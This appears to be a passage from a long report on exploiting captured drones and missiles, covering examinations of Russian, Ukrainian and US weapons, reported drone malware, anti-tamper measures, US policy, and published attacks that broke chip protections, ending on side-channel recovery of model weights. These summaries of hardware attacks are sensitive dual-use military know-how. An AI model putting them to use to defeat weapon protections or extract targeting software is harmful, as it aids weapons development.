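Nick, a radio specialist at DIU, told The Kyiv Independent that some Gerans can now steer themselves to a target that a pilot has selected, even if jamming cuts the link. He compared the recognition software to a street camera "that can detect a person". His account supports the modest reading of the 2025 Shahed teardown, in which the operator chooses the target and the computer tracks it. The camera and modem in the Geran-3 could have been used for this or for plain remote control.

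Examiners look for signs of how far an experiment has progressed. The institution keeps a Canon camera from a drone of late 2022, still in its shop casing, with its settings glued in place. A Sony from a few months later had no casing. A part attached to an existing drone suggests a trial, while a drone designed around the part suggests production. The letters "E" or "EE" on a tail fin probably mean "experiment". The Insider applied similar reasoning to a 32-element anti-jamming antenna from a Geran-4, twice the size of any previously known on a Russian drone. The mark of the Alabuga drone factory was engraved in the housing, where a trial batch might have had a sticker. These signs show what the builders intend, but a factory can still run short of parts or drop the design.

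### The magnetometer

When reporters visited the institution in autumn 2026, its newest find was a magnetometer from a Geran, received a week or two earlier. The researchers suspected it could keep a drone on course when satellite navigation is jammed, but one said they couldn't be sure "until we've completed all the necessary research". DIU was more definite about the American magnetometer in the updated Geran-4, saying it reduces gyroscope drift. If the two devices are of the same type, the researchers were either more cautious than DIU or considering a second use.

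An aircraft could find its position by comparing its magnetometer readings with a detailed map of the Earth's magnetic field, which varies from place to place with the rock below. Correcting a gyroscope doesn't require such a map. To navigate by magnetic map, Russia would first have to collect a large amount of magnetometer data, Beskrestnov said, according to Adevărul.

The sensor is the same in both cases, so the researchers would have to look in the drone's files. A stored map of magnetic variations would be strong evidence that the drone navigated by the field. If they found only a routine that corrects the heading, the sensor would be the modest refinement that DIU described. Software that radioed the readings back would suggest that Russia was still collecting data for the map.

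## Ukrainian and Western weapons examined by Russia

Russian specialists also take apart captured weapons, and the researchers in Kyiv believe the Russian institutions doing this are several times larger than their own. Public accounts of the work come mostly from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the Defence Ministry, soldiers known only by call sign and media close to the state. In several of these accounts, Russians claim to have read software or stored data, the second level of recovery, but outsiders have seen very little of that material.

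### Drones seized before take-off

The most detailed account concerns 13 small FPV drones, which a pilot normally flies using video from an on-board camera. The FSB seized them in July 2026 and said Ukrainian military intelligence had intended them for the Rostov-Central military airfield. In Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Рой птичек привёл к своему создателю*, a state television reporter watches specialists at a closed research institute in southern Russia open them.

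A researcher removed the main control board, connected its memory to a programming device and extracted the flight task. A laptop showed each drone in its own colour and a target square at the runway. The researcher said the drones would lose contact inside the square, so "one can assume" that they then steered themselves. According to the newspaper, the memory also held information about the operation, called "Spiderweb-2" after the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 that launched drones from lorries near Russian air bases.

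This is the best-supported Russian claim to the second level because a reporter saw the files on a screen, although the FSB and the institute decided what he saw. The claim about autonomy is an inference from where the radio link was expected to fail, and a drone flying on to a programmed point would fit the same data. The newspaper also says that the specialists dug into the "brains" of the AI, but the only result it reports is that the drone was probably assembled in a village near Kyiv. This must have come from other files or from the parts, because a detector's weights don't record where a drone was built.

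The institute worked in a shielded room because, according to the newspaper, sensors linked each drone to GPS satellites, which could have shown Ukrainian intelligence where the drones were. But a GPS receiver only receives signals, so it can't reveal its position by itself. The precaution makes sense if the drones also had a transmitter, such as a mobile modem.

Seized drones are much better specimens than wrecks because they have never flown or crashed, and with 13 of one type, examiners can ruin a few and still have others to study. Covert attacks of this kind are therefore particularly risky for the side that launches them, because the hardware may spend weeks in enemy territory before anyone uses it. As with the Molniya modules, a full copy of the memory would include any unencrypted detector.

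On 13 July the FSB announced another seizure of drones, 24 of them, meant to attack the Ukrainka airfield in the Amur region and the Shagol airfield near Chelyabinsk. According to RIA Novosti's *ФСБ рассказала о модулях управления БПЛА* (2026), the drones had crossed into the Bryansk region by balloon and by larger drone, and agents drove them across the country in cars carrying household appliances. The FSB said the drones had jamming-resistant "neural-network control modules" of British, American, Canadian and Swedish manufacture.

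The statement named no maker, so it barely reaches the first level. "British and American modules" could mean boards that anyone can buy, such as the British Raspberry Pi and the American Jetson. It could also mean purpose-built guidance units from a Western defence company, which would be a more valuable find.

### The Hornet's target list

A stronger but less well-supported claim concerns the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine has used in large numbers since early 2026. *«Когда посмотрели – были в шоке»* (2026), an article on the Russian regional news site Newsbash, reports that Russian jamming forced a Hornet to land undamaged. Yuri Knutov, a Russian commentator on air defence, said that specialists had found software in the drone that selects targets automatically.

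According to Knutov, the drone normally looks for tanks and armoured personnel carriers. When its battery runs critically low, it destroys itself by hitting another object, and the program allows civilian vehicles as targets. The article mentions buses, ambulances and fire engines. Knutov said the Ukrainian military had made these changes to the code.

If this is accurate, the examiners read both the class list and the instructions that act on it, which is more than Ukrainian officials have described recovering from the Molniya. But the article contains no code and no picture of the files, and the story that Ukraine programs drones to attack ambulances is useful propaganda for Russia. The article also doesn't explain how the specialists knew who had changed the program. They would have needed an unmodified Hornet for comparison, or some trace of the author in the files.

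Part of the story could be a misreading of a genuine class list. The 80 categories of the public YOLO weights include "bus", so a detector built on them might recognise buses even if nobody intended to attack them. Ambulances and fire engines are not among the 80, so a developer would have to add them, whether the drone was meant to attack them or avoid them. Only the instructions around the detector would show which was intended.

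The low-battery routine is plausible because a drone that dives at something before its power runs out also destroys its computer, which would give crude protection against capture. The Hornet that Knutov described landed intact, so the routine either didn't start or didn't work.

### Field laboratories and official statements

Russian units also have workshops near the front. Life.ru's *Разведчики ВС РФ модернизируют трофейную технику украинской армии* (2026) relays an interview with the commander of the 74th Separate Reconnaissance Battalion, call sign "Garpun", by the state news agency TASS. He said that a laboratory in Russia's "North" group of forces breaks into the software of downed drones and reads their routes and frequencies. His claim is believable because the Ukrainian 310th regiment's workshop does very similar work, but he gave no example.

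Lenta.ru's *ВС России начали изучать сбитый натовский дрон-матку* (2026) describes a "NATO-made" carrier drone that takes off vertically, can lift about 20 kg, and released small attack drones two or three kilometres from their targets. A technician with the 11th Army Corps said air defences had shot it down and his team was restoring it. He described the airframe and its job, which is the first level.

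Two general statements from Moscow are harder to assess because, as Lenta.ru relays them, neither names a missile or a drone. According to Lenta.ru's *«Чернозем» сделает иностранный БПЛА российским* (2026), Colonel General Vasily Trushin, who chairs the armed forces' military-scientific committee, said in February 2026 that engineers had finished studying a considerable number of foreign weapons used by Ukraine. In September a Defence Ministry institute for armoured vehicles credited captured equipment with dozens of new technical solutions.

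An examiner would recover different things from different missiles. The American ATACMS, a ballistic missile, steers by inertial and satellite navigation, so it has no target detector to recover. Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile, compares an infrared picture with a stored image of its target at the end of its flight, so an intact one might contain mission data much like the terrain images in a Geran.

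| Weapon | Who vouches for the claim | What outsiders were shown | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 FPV drones, Rostov | FSB, an unnamed institute, state television | Routes and a target square on a screen | 2 |
| Hornet | Yuri Knutov | His description | 2, claimed |
| Drones in the "North" group's laboratory | Battalion commander, through TASS | His description | 2, claimed |
| 24 FPV drones, Amur and Chelyabinsk | FSB | A statement | 1, claimed |
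| Carrier drone | Technician, 11th Army Corps | His description | 1 |
| Vampire drones | Defence Ministry | Video of repaired drones | 1, and reuse |

None of these accounts describes a copied model file, and Ukrainian drones may contain fewer such files than Russian ones. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT, quotes Serhii Beskrestnov as saying in September that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks on drones and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. The quotation clearly serves RT's interests, but Beskrestnov is a Ukrainian official and had little reason to invent the claim.

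### Flying captured drones again

Russian units often want a captured drone more for reuse than for the information in it. News.ru's *Российские мастерские модернизируют трофейные дроны ВСУ на СВО* describes a Defence Ministry video from May 2026 in which an operator shows a repaired Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian bomber drone. Technicians had installed Russian firmware (the basic software on a device's chips), tested the camera and motors, and 3D-printed new release mechanisms for four munitions. The ministry said such work goes on daily.

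Installing new firmware overwrites the old, so a unit can reuse a drone without learning anything from its software. The video is therefore evidence of reuse. It also suggests that at least some Vampires had no effective lock against reprogramming, unless the technicians had replaced the board.

A newer device makes the lock less important. On 18 November, Izvestia's *Ценный «Чернозем»* (2026) reported on a module called Chernozem ("black earth"), which replaces the control unit of a captured FPV drone in a few minutes without reprogramming. According to Lenta.ru, it consists of an on-board computer and a flight controller. Izvestia relied on unnamed sources, so it isn't clear how many modules exist or how well they work.

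Chernozem may be evidence that Ukrainian locks had become a serious obstacle, but a single replacement unit also saves a workshop from learning the many different boards and programs in captured drones. A lock on the old controller can't stop a technician from removing it. The technician can reuse the frame, motors, battery and perhaps the camera, but loses any detector that ran on the old controller. That controller can go to a laboratory, where the lock can still hinder recovery of the detector.

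### The malware reports of 2025

In spring 2025, Russian drone operators began to complain that captured Ukrainian drones contained computer viruses. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* quotes a Telegram channel that trains Russian operators. The channel described three variants. One burns out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone, and another blocks every attempt to reprogram the chip. The third stays hidden until the drone flies again, then lets the Ukrainians take control or reports the location of the operator and the workshop.

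Of the three variants, the reprogramming lock is the most plausible, because ordinary control chips come with such locks built in. A technician who didn't expect one might well call it a virus. Damage to a USB port is also possible, but software alone can't normally cause it. The drone would need a circuit that sends too high a voltage back through the cable, and devices that do this are sold to the public.

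The hidden takeover is the hardest to believe in the form described. New firmware normally overwrites what was there, so the program would have to sit in a part that the technicians didn't reprogram, such as the radio. It would also need a link back to Ukrainian forces. The channel said that neither connecting the drone nor reprogramming it reveals the program, so it is unclear how the operators found it. They may have inferred it from drones that flew off or workshops that came under fire, but jamming and ordinary radio direction-finding can cause the same losses.

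There is much less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Forbes based an article on a Reddit video, which iHLS describes as "purportedly" filmed by Russian soldiers, and others then repeated the Forbes article. The Reddit post lists the same three effects as the Telegram channel, so the two probably have a common origin. The reports contain no independent examination of an infected drone. The Lowdown Blog's *Ukraine's "Trojan Horse" Drones Infect Kremlin Computers, Expose Russian Pilots* (2025), which reprints the Forbes article, calls the threats "relatively minor" because they mostly affect the drone or the one computer it is connected to, not a whole network.

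Forbes, as summarised by Euromaidan Press, said the malware was meant to stop Russia from studying or reusing the drones and to locate Russian operators. It would probably be better at preventing reuse than study. A front-line workshop that repairs many drones on one laptop loses a working day if a port fails, but a laboratory can use a computer it is prepared to lose, as the institute near Rostov could with its shielded room and 13 specimens.

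The Telegram channel advised operators to check each drone's drivers and to disable all other ports on the computer. Doing this for every drone would slow a workshop down even if the rumour of infected drones were false.

### What protection costs

Encryption and secure boot come with the Jetson module, so the builder's main expense is labour. If setting up the keys and testing the result took ten minutes per drone, a factory building 1,500 drones a month would need 250 hours of work a month, or between one and two full-time employees, which is a small expense. Extra hardware, such as a sensor that detects opening or a battery that powers an erase circuit, costs more. Adding $350 of hardware to a $35,000 drone would raise its price by one per cent. On an FPV drone that costs several hundred dollars, the same parts might double the price, and their weight would reduce the explosive charge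 or the range.

The larger drawback for Ukraine is probably that locks make drones harder to repair. Its crews change frequencies and settings near the front, sometimes within days of a Russian change, and a lock also stops Ukrainian technicians who don't have the key. A brigade that has the key must protect it, because one captured laptop could expose every drone that uses that key. A drone that damages computers also endangers its own side, since Ukrainian soldiers recover drones that failed or that their own jammers brought down.

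Russia faces the same choice and seems to have protected its reusable Orlans better than its Molniyas. The value of a lock also depends on what the drone contains. A lock is hardly worth the trouble on a plain FPV drone, because the drone has little worth reading apart from its frequencies and Chernozem, if it works as described, makes even a locked one reusable. A lock makes more sense on a drone with a detector, and it may need to hold only until the builder next retrains the model.

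### Using a weapon that the enemy may capture

An army can prevent a weapon's capture by keeping it away from the front. This makes the most sense when the weapon depends on surprise and exists in small numbers. But a weapon in storage collects none of the combat images needed to keep a detector accurate. Ukraine accepted the risk of capture in its reported tests over occupied Crimea, where Russia would recover any weapons that failed. Beskrestnov attributed the small number of autonomous Ukrainian drones to a Russian lead rather than to secrecy.

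The United States took a similar risk in 2026 with LUCAS, the attack drone it had copied from the Shahed. *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech* (Jacobs) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the copying began with a Shahed recovered from Ukraine. Former defence officials said it was the first known time in about half a century that the US military had reverse-engineered foreign technology for its own use. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reported the drone's first strikes on Iran on 28 February.

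Less than a month later, Iran showed a LUCAS drone on the ground in a video from the Fars news agency. Okezone's *Pamerkan Bangkai LUCAS, Iran Klaim Tembak Jatuh 131 Drone AS* (2026) describes it as black, with a delta wing, a short nose and a rear propeller. The Revolutionary Guard said it had shot down two LUCAS drones on 23 March. In July Iran published footage of what it said was another interception, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Иран сообщил о перехвате БПЛА LUCAS* (2026). In October its army said it had shot one down over the port of Bandar Abbas, and state television's English-language channel published a photograph of the wreckage. The United States had not confirmed that loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) was published.

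These pictures show the outside of the aircraft, so they support the first level at most. The airframe would teach Iranian engineers little, since it is close to their own, but the electronics would be more interesting. *What is LUCAS?* (Mishra, 2026) cites a US official as saying that people stay in charge of decisions when the drones attack as a swarm, and adds that some versions have satellite communications. Every drone in a swarm has to carry the coordination software and, unless the designers give each drone its own keys, the same keys for recognising the others.

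A weapon that an army uses in large numbers will almost certainly fall into enemy hands in readable condition. Five manufacturers can each build about 300 LUCAS drones a month, according to Jacobs. If one drone in a hundred came down with its storage intact (an assumed rate), launching a month's production would yield about 15 readable drones, and 300 launches would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Designers may be able to protect the files on such a drone, but they cannot expect to keep the enemy from examining its hardware.

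Iran could pass the wrecks to Russia or China, which could study them too. The Marine Corps had ordered about 6,000 of the drones for the Indo-Pacific, but the Pentagon sent them to the Middle East when the war with Iran began.

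## Anti-tamper measures and how they have held up

An attack drone has to start its computer, load its detector and find its target with nobody present to enter a code, as a phone's owner can. Whatever unlocks its files must therefore be on board at launch, and anyone who recovers the drone may find it. Designers can make that harder in several ways, but researchers have broken the protection of some of the kinds of chip that examiners have found in Russian drones.

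### The key in an unattended weapon

The simplest solution is to build the key into the weapon. The weapon will then start by itself after years in a warehouse, and the launch crew has no secrets that the enemy could capture. The Jetson Orin's disk encryption works this way.

The alternative is to load the key shortly before launch into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Once a downed drone's battery is empty, its storage holds only encrypted data and the key is gone. Air forces already load keys for secure radios before a flight. The method could be easy to implement on a small drone. NVIDIA's disk encryption uses LUKS, the usual Linux format, which can also take a passphrase from outside the device. A 3 MB detector takes a fraction of a second to encrypt, so the crew's laptop could generate a new key for every flight and delete it afterwards.

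The drawback is reliability. A brief power failure in flight would restart the computer without its key, and the drone would lose its detector. A backup battery would prevent this, but it would also preserve the key after a crash. Crews under fire might also forget to load the key or load the wrong one.

A drone that lands softly with charge left in its battery is still exposed. The V2U can fly for about an hour, so one caught in a net after 20 minutes would have about two-thirds of its charge left. Its computer uses much less power than a propeller motor, so it might run for hours, and examiners who reached it in time would find it working with everything unlocked. Nothing published about the captured drones suggests that their builders used launch keys.

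### Encryption, secure boot and stored keys

Encrypting the storage helps most when the drone is damaged. If the files are unencrypted, only the memory chip has to survive the crash. If the key depends on the processor, as on the Jetson, the processor also has to survive in working order. Suppose each survives three crashes in ten. If these events were independent, both would survive about one crash in ten. The two parts sit close together, so the figure would probably be between one and three in ten.

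Secure boot prevents examiners from starting the module with their own software, but the module will accept any program with the right signature, including an old one with known flaws. Phone and car makers fix such flaws by sending out updates, but a captured drone will never receive one, so examiners can still exploit any flaw that researchers discover after its launch.

Designers can store a key in fuses or in a small battery-backed memory. Fuses hold the key for decades without power, which suits a missile in storage, but a circuit can erase the battery-backed memory instantly. Until that memory is erased, the key in it can be stolen. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, a 2020 paper on encrypted chips by Ender, Moradi and Paar, describes an earlier attack in which researchers extracted a key from this kind of memory by heating parts of the chip with a laser.

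None of these measures protects the detector in working memory while it runs. NVIDIA's release notes for *Jetson Linux 35.2.1* list memory encryption on the Orin as a new feature. Memory encryption generally scrambles data moving between the processor and the memory chips, so an examiner who taps the connections gets nothing useful. But programs on the processor still work with unscrambled data, so someone who controls the running system could copy the model. Encryption also doesn't stop the chip from giving off emissions, from which laboratories have tried to infer weights.

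### Sensors and coatings

A tamper sensor triggers erasure of the key when it detects that someone is opening the case or disturbing the power supply. Erasing the key is much quicker than erasing the files, because a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, while overwriting a whole drive could take most of an hour.

The tamper sensor needs power after the landing. If it is too sensitive, a catapult launch or a nearby explosion could trigger it and erase the drone's detection model on the way to the target. An erase function can also fail to run when it should, as one reportedly did on the RQ-170. The safest combination is probably a sensor with a battery-backed key, because the key disappears if the battery dies. A key stored in fuses would remain if the sensor had no power.

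Protective coatings and shields make it harder to reach the chip. After a successful attack on one of its processors, Nvidia suggested that builders use epoxy that resists heat and solvents, and metal shields that can't be removed. An examiner may ruin several boards before getting through such a coating, which matters if only one has survived. But *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021), which describes the attack, points out that someone who wants to open a single device could move the chip to a board of their own design. A thick coating also traps heat, which is a disadvantage for a computer that processes video.

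Some products have seals that show whether anyone has opened them. These help an owner who gets the device back or can inspect it at a foreign customer's base, but they are useless on a one-way drone. The malware that Ukraine reportedly put on its drones served a similar purpose to a sensor or coating, but it worked by making the drones risky to examine.

### Self-destruction and vanishing chips

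The warhead destroys the computer in many attack drones, but not in those that fail to detonate. A separate small charge with its own trigger would destroy the electronics in some of these, but it would add weight and endanger the crews who carry and repair the drones. The charge would have to destroy the memory chip, which can survive damage that wrecks the rest of the board.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, looked for a less violent method. In 2013 it started its Vanishing Programmable Resources programme to develop electronics that work normally until a signal makes them fall apart. It was concerned that armed forces leave sensors and radios across the battlefield and can't collect them all. In 2014 it gave IBM a contract of about $3.5 million to work on chips with a strained glass base that would shatter into powder. The following year PARC, Xerox's research centre, demonstrated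 a chip on stressed glass that broke into tiny pieces when a light signal switched on a small heater.

If the key and the model were both on such a chip, breaking it would destroy both, whatever equipment the examiners had. The weak point is the trigger, which could fail in the same ways as a tamper sensor. No armed force seems to have announced a weapon that uses the technology. It would also suit cheap drones poorly, because their builders buy finished computer modules and have no influence over what the chips are made of.

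### What a Jetson offers its buyer

NVIDIA leaves secure boot and disk encryption for the buyer to set up, so a module presumably ships with both turned off. NVIDIA's steps for setting up secure boot include making a pair of signing keys and several other keys, burning the module's fuses, and installing software signed with the new keys. The fuses are permanent, so a factory that burns the wrong value may ruin the module, and one that loses its signing key can no longer install new software.

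Nvidia made a different choice in an older release of its software for cars, where encryption of the user's data is "enabled by default", according to its *Linux-based Disk Encryption*. The Jetson is partly a product for developers, who change their software all the time and would find locks a nuisance. Nvidia's default for the Jetson suits them, but a drone factory that buys the same module gets the same default.

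Companies that ship devices without secure boot may be unable to add it later. In *Can BootROM Secure Boot be enabled in the field via OTA*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer asked whether a software update over the network could enable secure boot on devices his company had already shipped. The company could enable it in the laboratory but couldn't recall the devices. A drone factory has less of a problem because its products last only weeks. It can ship one batch without secure boot and enable it on the next, and the enemy keeps access only to the drones it has already collected.

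Once a module's secure boot fuses are burned, it is nearly worthless to a second-hand buyer who doesn't have the signing key. If many of the Jetsons in Russian weapons are second-hand, as Nvidia's statement about resellers suggests, their previous owners must have left secure boot off. The new owners can still burn the fuses, so the modules may not stay open.

For a cheap drone, then, the starting point is an open computer, and the Molniya modules suggest that some builders leave it that way.

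### The American programme

The United States has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999, when the Department of Defense directed each military service to build anti-tamper techniques into its weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the reasons for the policy in *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004). An opponent who exploits a captured American weapon could weaken the country's military advantage, shorten the weapon's useful life in combat and erode the industry's technological lead.

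Programme managers had trouble with the first step, deciding which technologies were critical enough to protect. GAO found that the decision was subjective and different people could reach different conclusions.

The problems persisted in 2008. GAO's *Departmentwide Direction Is Needed for Implementation of the Anti-tamper Policy* (2008) noted that opponents could get hold of weapons through export, theft, or loss in combat and on routine missions. Threat assessments were inconsistent. GAO explained that if an assessment is too low, the technology is left exposed, and if it is too high, the programme pays for more protection than it needs. Managers also lacked models for estimating risk and cost, so they couldn't easily tell how much protection was enough.

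One programme could also protect a technology that another left unprotected, according to Government Executive's *Defense urged to take steps to prevent systems tampering* (2008). This matters because an opponent needs only the least protected copy. The auditors called for a formal department-wide directive, and defence officials agreed.

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), Directive 5200.47E, took more than seven years to produce and replaced memoranda of 1999 and 2001. It defines anti-tamper as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical information in weapons, so a measure can meet the official definition without keeping that information secret permanently.

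The directive addresses several of the auditors' complaints. The Air Force leads the work for the whole department and has to compare programmes so that the same technology gets equivalent protection in each. People from outside a programme have to evaluate its protection. The National Security Agency confirms that the cryptography is as strong as the rest of the design. The Air Force must also confirm that a weapon containing critical information meets the requirements before it is exported.

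The budget of the Air Force's lead office also grew. The Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2005) gives a budget of $8.5 million for fiscal year 2004. In a later budget document, the Air Force requested $47.2 million for 2020 and planned $53.7 million for 2024. These sums don't cover all anti-tamper spending, so they can't show what it costs to protect a typical weapon.

The published changes since 2015 are mostly administrative. In December 2020 the department moved responsibility for the policy to its under secretary for research and engineering. The US Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) made the directive part of binding Air Force rules. The mission statement published by the Air & Space Forces Association in 2024 includes preventing the development of countermeasures to US systems, the fourth level of recovery.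 The technical guidance is probably secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the designs have changed.

The LUCAS drones that came down in Iran in 2026 are the kind of case the policy exists for. The directive covers programmes for urgent operational needs, so a drone developed in a hurry isn't exempt. But it applies only to weapons that contain critical information, and it requires anti-tamper only "when warranted", depending on the consequences of a compromise and the expected exposure. Officials could reasonably decide that a cheap copy of an Iranian airframe contains nothing critical. The swarm software is a harder case because exposure is almost certain, and an opponent who understood it could try to disrupt the whole group. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have said whether LUCAS has any anti-tamper protection.

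### Three published tests of protected chips

Governments don't publish the results of their own tests, so the best public evidence comes from academic researchers who attacked commercial chips and reported their findings to the makers. Two of the best-known studies concern FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can configure for a particular task. A file called the bitstream describes the configuration. Anyone who can read it can copy or study the design, so FPGA makers offer bitstream encryption.

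Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, examined the ProASIC3, an American FPGA with defence customers. Ender and colleagues broke the bitstream encryption on the 7-Series from Xilinx, one of the two leading FPGA makers. Bittner and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, the processor on Nvidia's Jetson TX2 module. The table gives the figures each team reported.

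| Study | Access | Equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skorobogatov and Woods, ProASIC3 | The chip itself | Under $100 of components to get the encryption key | One day for a factory key, 0.01 seconds for the encryption key | The design could be read and changed |
| Ender and colleagues, 7-Series | The chip's configuration interface | Nothing sophisticated | 3 hours 42 minutes for one mid-sized chip | The whole design decrypted, and forged designs accepted |
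| Bittner and colleagues, Tegra X2 | The module | Cheap and easy to buy | About eight hours for the first success, then seconds | Full control of the start-up process and keys for later stages |

The ProASIC3 study led to a public dispute with the chip's maker, Microsemi. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes both sides. Microsemi said it disabled the internal test facility on every chip it shipped and only the customer's own passcode could open it. It added that customers could choose a security setting that blocked the facility completely. The researchers replied that they could extract the passcode, and that one factory key worked on four product families. An attacker would then need to find that key only once. They also said the strongest setting could be defeated.

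SecurityWeek pointed out that if Microsemi was right, it was unclear what kind of device the researchers had tested. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later confirmed the researchers had found its factory test interface. He also rejected press claims that China had planted a backdoor. A test interface that opens with a common key is a weakness whatever its purpose, so the argument about the word "backdoor" matters little to someone choosing a chip for a missile.

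The ProASIC3 figures warrant some caution because the researchers were promoting a patented method. They said it could do in 0.01 seconds what took an hour with conventional equipment costing $50,000 to $100,000. Even if they exaggerated the speed, a weapon that resists the conventional attack for only an hour is not well protected. Skorobogatov wrote that only a new chip design could remove the flaw and that measures on existing chips could only make an attack slower and more expensive. Microchip, which bought Microsemi in 2018, continued to sell the ProASIC3 family.

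In the Xilinx attack, the researchers got the chip to decrypt the file for them, without learning the key. The attack therefore worked whether the key was in fuses or in battery-backed memory, as long as it was still there. Erasing the key when the drone lost power would have defeated the attack.

Xilinx confirmed the flaw within a day in September 2019 and acknowledged that no patch was possible without changing the silicon. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) says that only replacing the chip removes the risk. The researchers thought the attack might be possible remotely on some systems, but Xilinx told eeNews Europe, for *Starbleed vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs*, that the only proven way required close physical access. It advised customers to design systems that make such access difficult. This was a reasonable response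 for a factory or a data centre, but an enemy who has captured a drone already has physical access to it.

The attack didn't work on the later UltraScale series from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022. But AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) describes a flaw in how those chips check signatures. Ender, Moradi and Paar were among the people who reported the flaw.

In September 2026 AMD acknowledged another attack on the 7-Series, in which a researcher recovered parts of a design by optical probing. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) says the attack requires specialised laboratory equipment and access to the back of the bare silicon. It affects designs that decrypt files inside the configurable part of the chip. AMD told customers to treat physical possession of the device as "out-of-scope" for its confidentiality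 guarantees, which therefore do not cover chips in captured weapons.

The Tegra X2 study found that the chip still contained a test program meant only for Nvidia's use. The researchers activated it by briefly disturbing the power supply at the right moment during start-up. They estimated that the keys they extracted would let an attacker decrypt the software that a product's builder had added.

Nvidia reproduced the attack. It said that all its newer Tegra chips, which would include the Orin, contained countermeasures, but the researchers had not tested this. They noted that software updates can't easily prevent the attack, so the TX2 modules already in use presumably remain vulnerable.

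### What this means for the Lancet and the Shahed

The Tegra X2 study applies directly to the Lancet, because the photographs from March 2023 show a Jetson TX2. The encryption and secure boot on that module would not have stopped a competent laboratory for long. NVIDIA's *Secureboot on Jetson AGX Xavier and Jetson TX2 Devices* describes how to set up secure boot, but whether ZALA used it isn't public. If it didn't, examiners could have copied the storage without the attack.

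Reports of a Xilinx Zynq chip in the Lancet drone don't specify which of the two Zynq generations it was. If it was a Zynq-7000, it belongs to the same generation as the chips that Ender and colleagues attacked, but Xilinx said in 2020 that the Zynq-7000 was resistant to the attack because it checks signatures before it accepts a file.

*Breaking RSA Authentication on Zynq-7000 SoC and Beyond* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2023) describes a flaw in Xilinx's start-up software that let the researchers bypass this check and recover a complete encrypted design. They reported it on 8 March 2022, and Xilinx released a fix on 25 March. AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq-7000* (2022), published the following month, classes the exploit as a physical attack that could turn the device into a "decryption oracle", which decrypts whatever the attacker gives it.

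This flaw was in software, so a builder could correct it in new products, but a Lancet built with the old version would remain vulnerable. The Lancet in the photographs came down about a year after the correction, and nobody has said publicly which version it carried. Breaking the Zynq might not yield the detector. If the designers used it to prepare video and ran the detector on the Jetson, the Zynq would contain a video circuit and no weights.

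The Shahed-136 also has a chip from the affected series. Hackaday's *Teardown of a Shahed 136 Gimbaled Camera* (2026) reports that a stabilised thermal camera contained an Artix-7 board, and that the board "presumably" performs machine vision or something similar. The electronics were development boards and modules that anyone can buy online. Builders who use ready-made development boards may well leave encryption off, in which case examiners could read the configuration file directly from the memory chip next to the FPGA.

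The V2U, the Shahed MS, the S-71M and the Molniyas of 2026 all had a Jetson Orin, so we can't judge from the Tegra X2 attack how well they could be protected. In all three studies, the researchers worked on undamaged chips with reliable power, not on captured weapons, and could buy another chip if they broke one.

### What the delay is worth

The times in the table understate the attacker's work because they leave out the preparation. Bittner and colleagues first had to find out how the chip starts, and they had a development board on which they could run their own test programs. But they needed to prepare only once, and after the first success, repeating the attack took less than ten seconds. An army that captures many drones of the same type has the same advantage. Since the detector is usually identical on all of them, extracting it from one is enough, even if each drone has its own key.

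How much the delay helps the builder therefore depends on how often the builder changes the detector and the lock. If examiners need six weeks to open the lock and the builder replaces the detector every thirteen weeks, the examiners have seven weeks to use the first detector they recover. When the next one arrives, they already know how to open the lock, so they have almost the full thirteen weeks. To gain another six weeks, the builder would have to change the lock as well, which may mean buying a different module.

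Protection also reduces the number of people who can extract data from a captured weapon. The 310th regiment's workshop can open an unprotected drive, but it probably has nobody who could repeat the Tegra X2 attack without months of practice. Most military workshops cannot optically probe silicon, though a large state laboratory or a university could. A protected drone would therefore be more likely to be sent from the front to a central laboratory, and the units facing that type of drone would have to wait for the results.

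Chip protection helps less against an enemy with capable allies. If Iran sent a protected chip from a LUCAS drone to Russia or China, the lock would delay extraction of the model by little more than the time needed to negotiate and ship the wreck, though that could still be weeks.

Protection that cannot be updated is least useful in weapons with a long service life. The Tegra X2 came out in January 2016, and researchers broke its start-up protection about five years later. Ender and colleagues note that FPGAs can remain in use for decades, so a missile designer has to choose a chip years before anyone knows its flaws. A drone that reaches the front a few weeks after it leaves the factory can carry the newest module and software. But if it crashes intact and the enemy keeps it, its protection will only weaken over time.

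## Laboratory attempts to read model weights from a running device

Examiners who know no way around either the secure boot or the disk encryption on a drone's Jetson Orin can try a side-channel attack if the module still works. Such attacks exploit slight variations in the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have used them to work out weights on several kinds of chip, including two Jetson modules. So far they have recovered only parts of networks, and a November 2026 simulation suggests that the remaining parts are much harder to recover.

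### Guessing one weight

Most of these attacks use correlation power analysis, a method borrowed from cryptography. The attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the signal would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with measurements.

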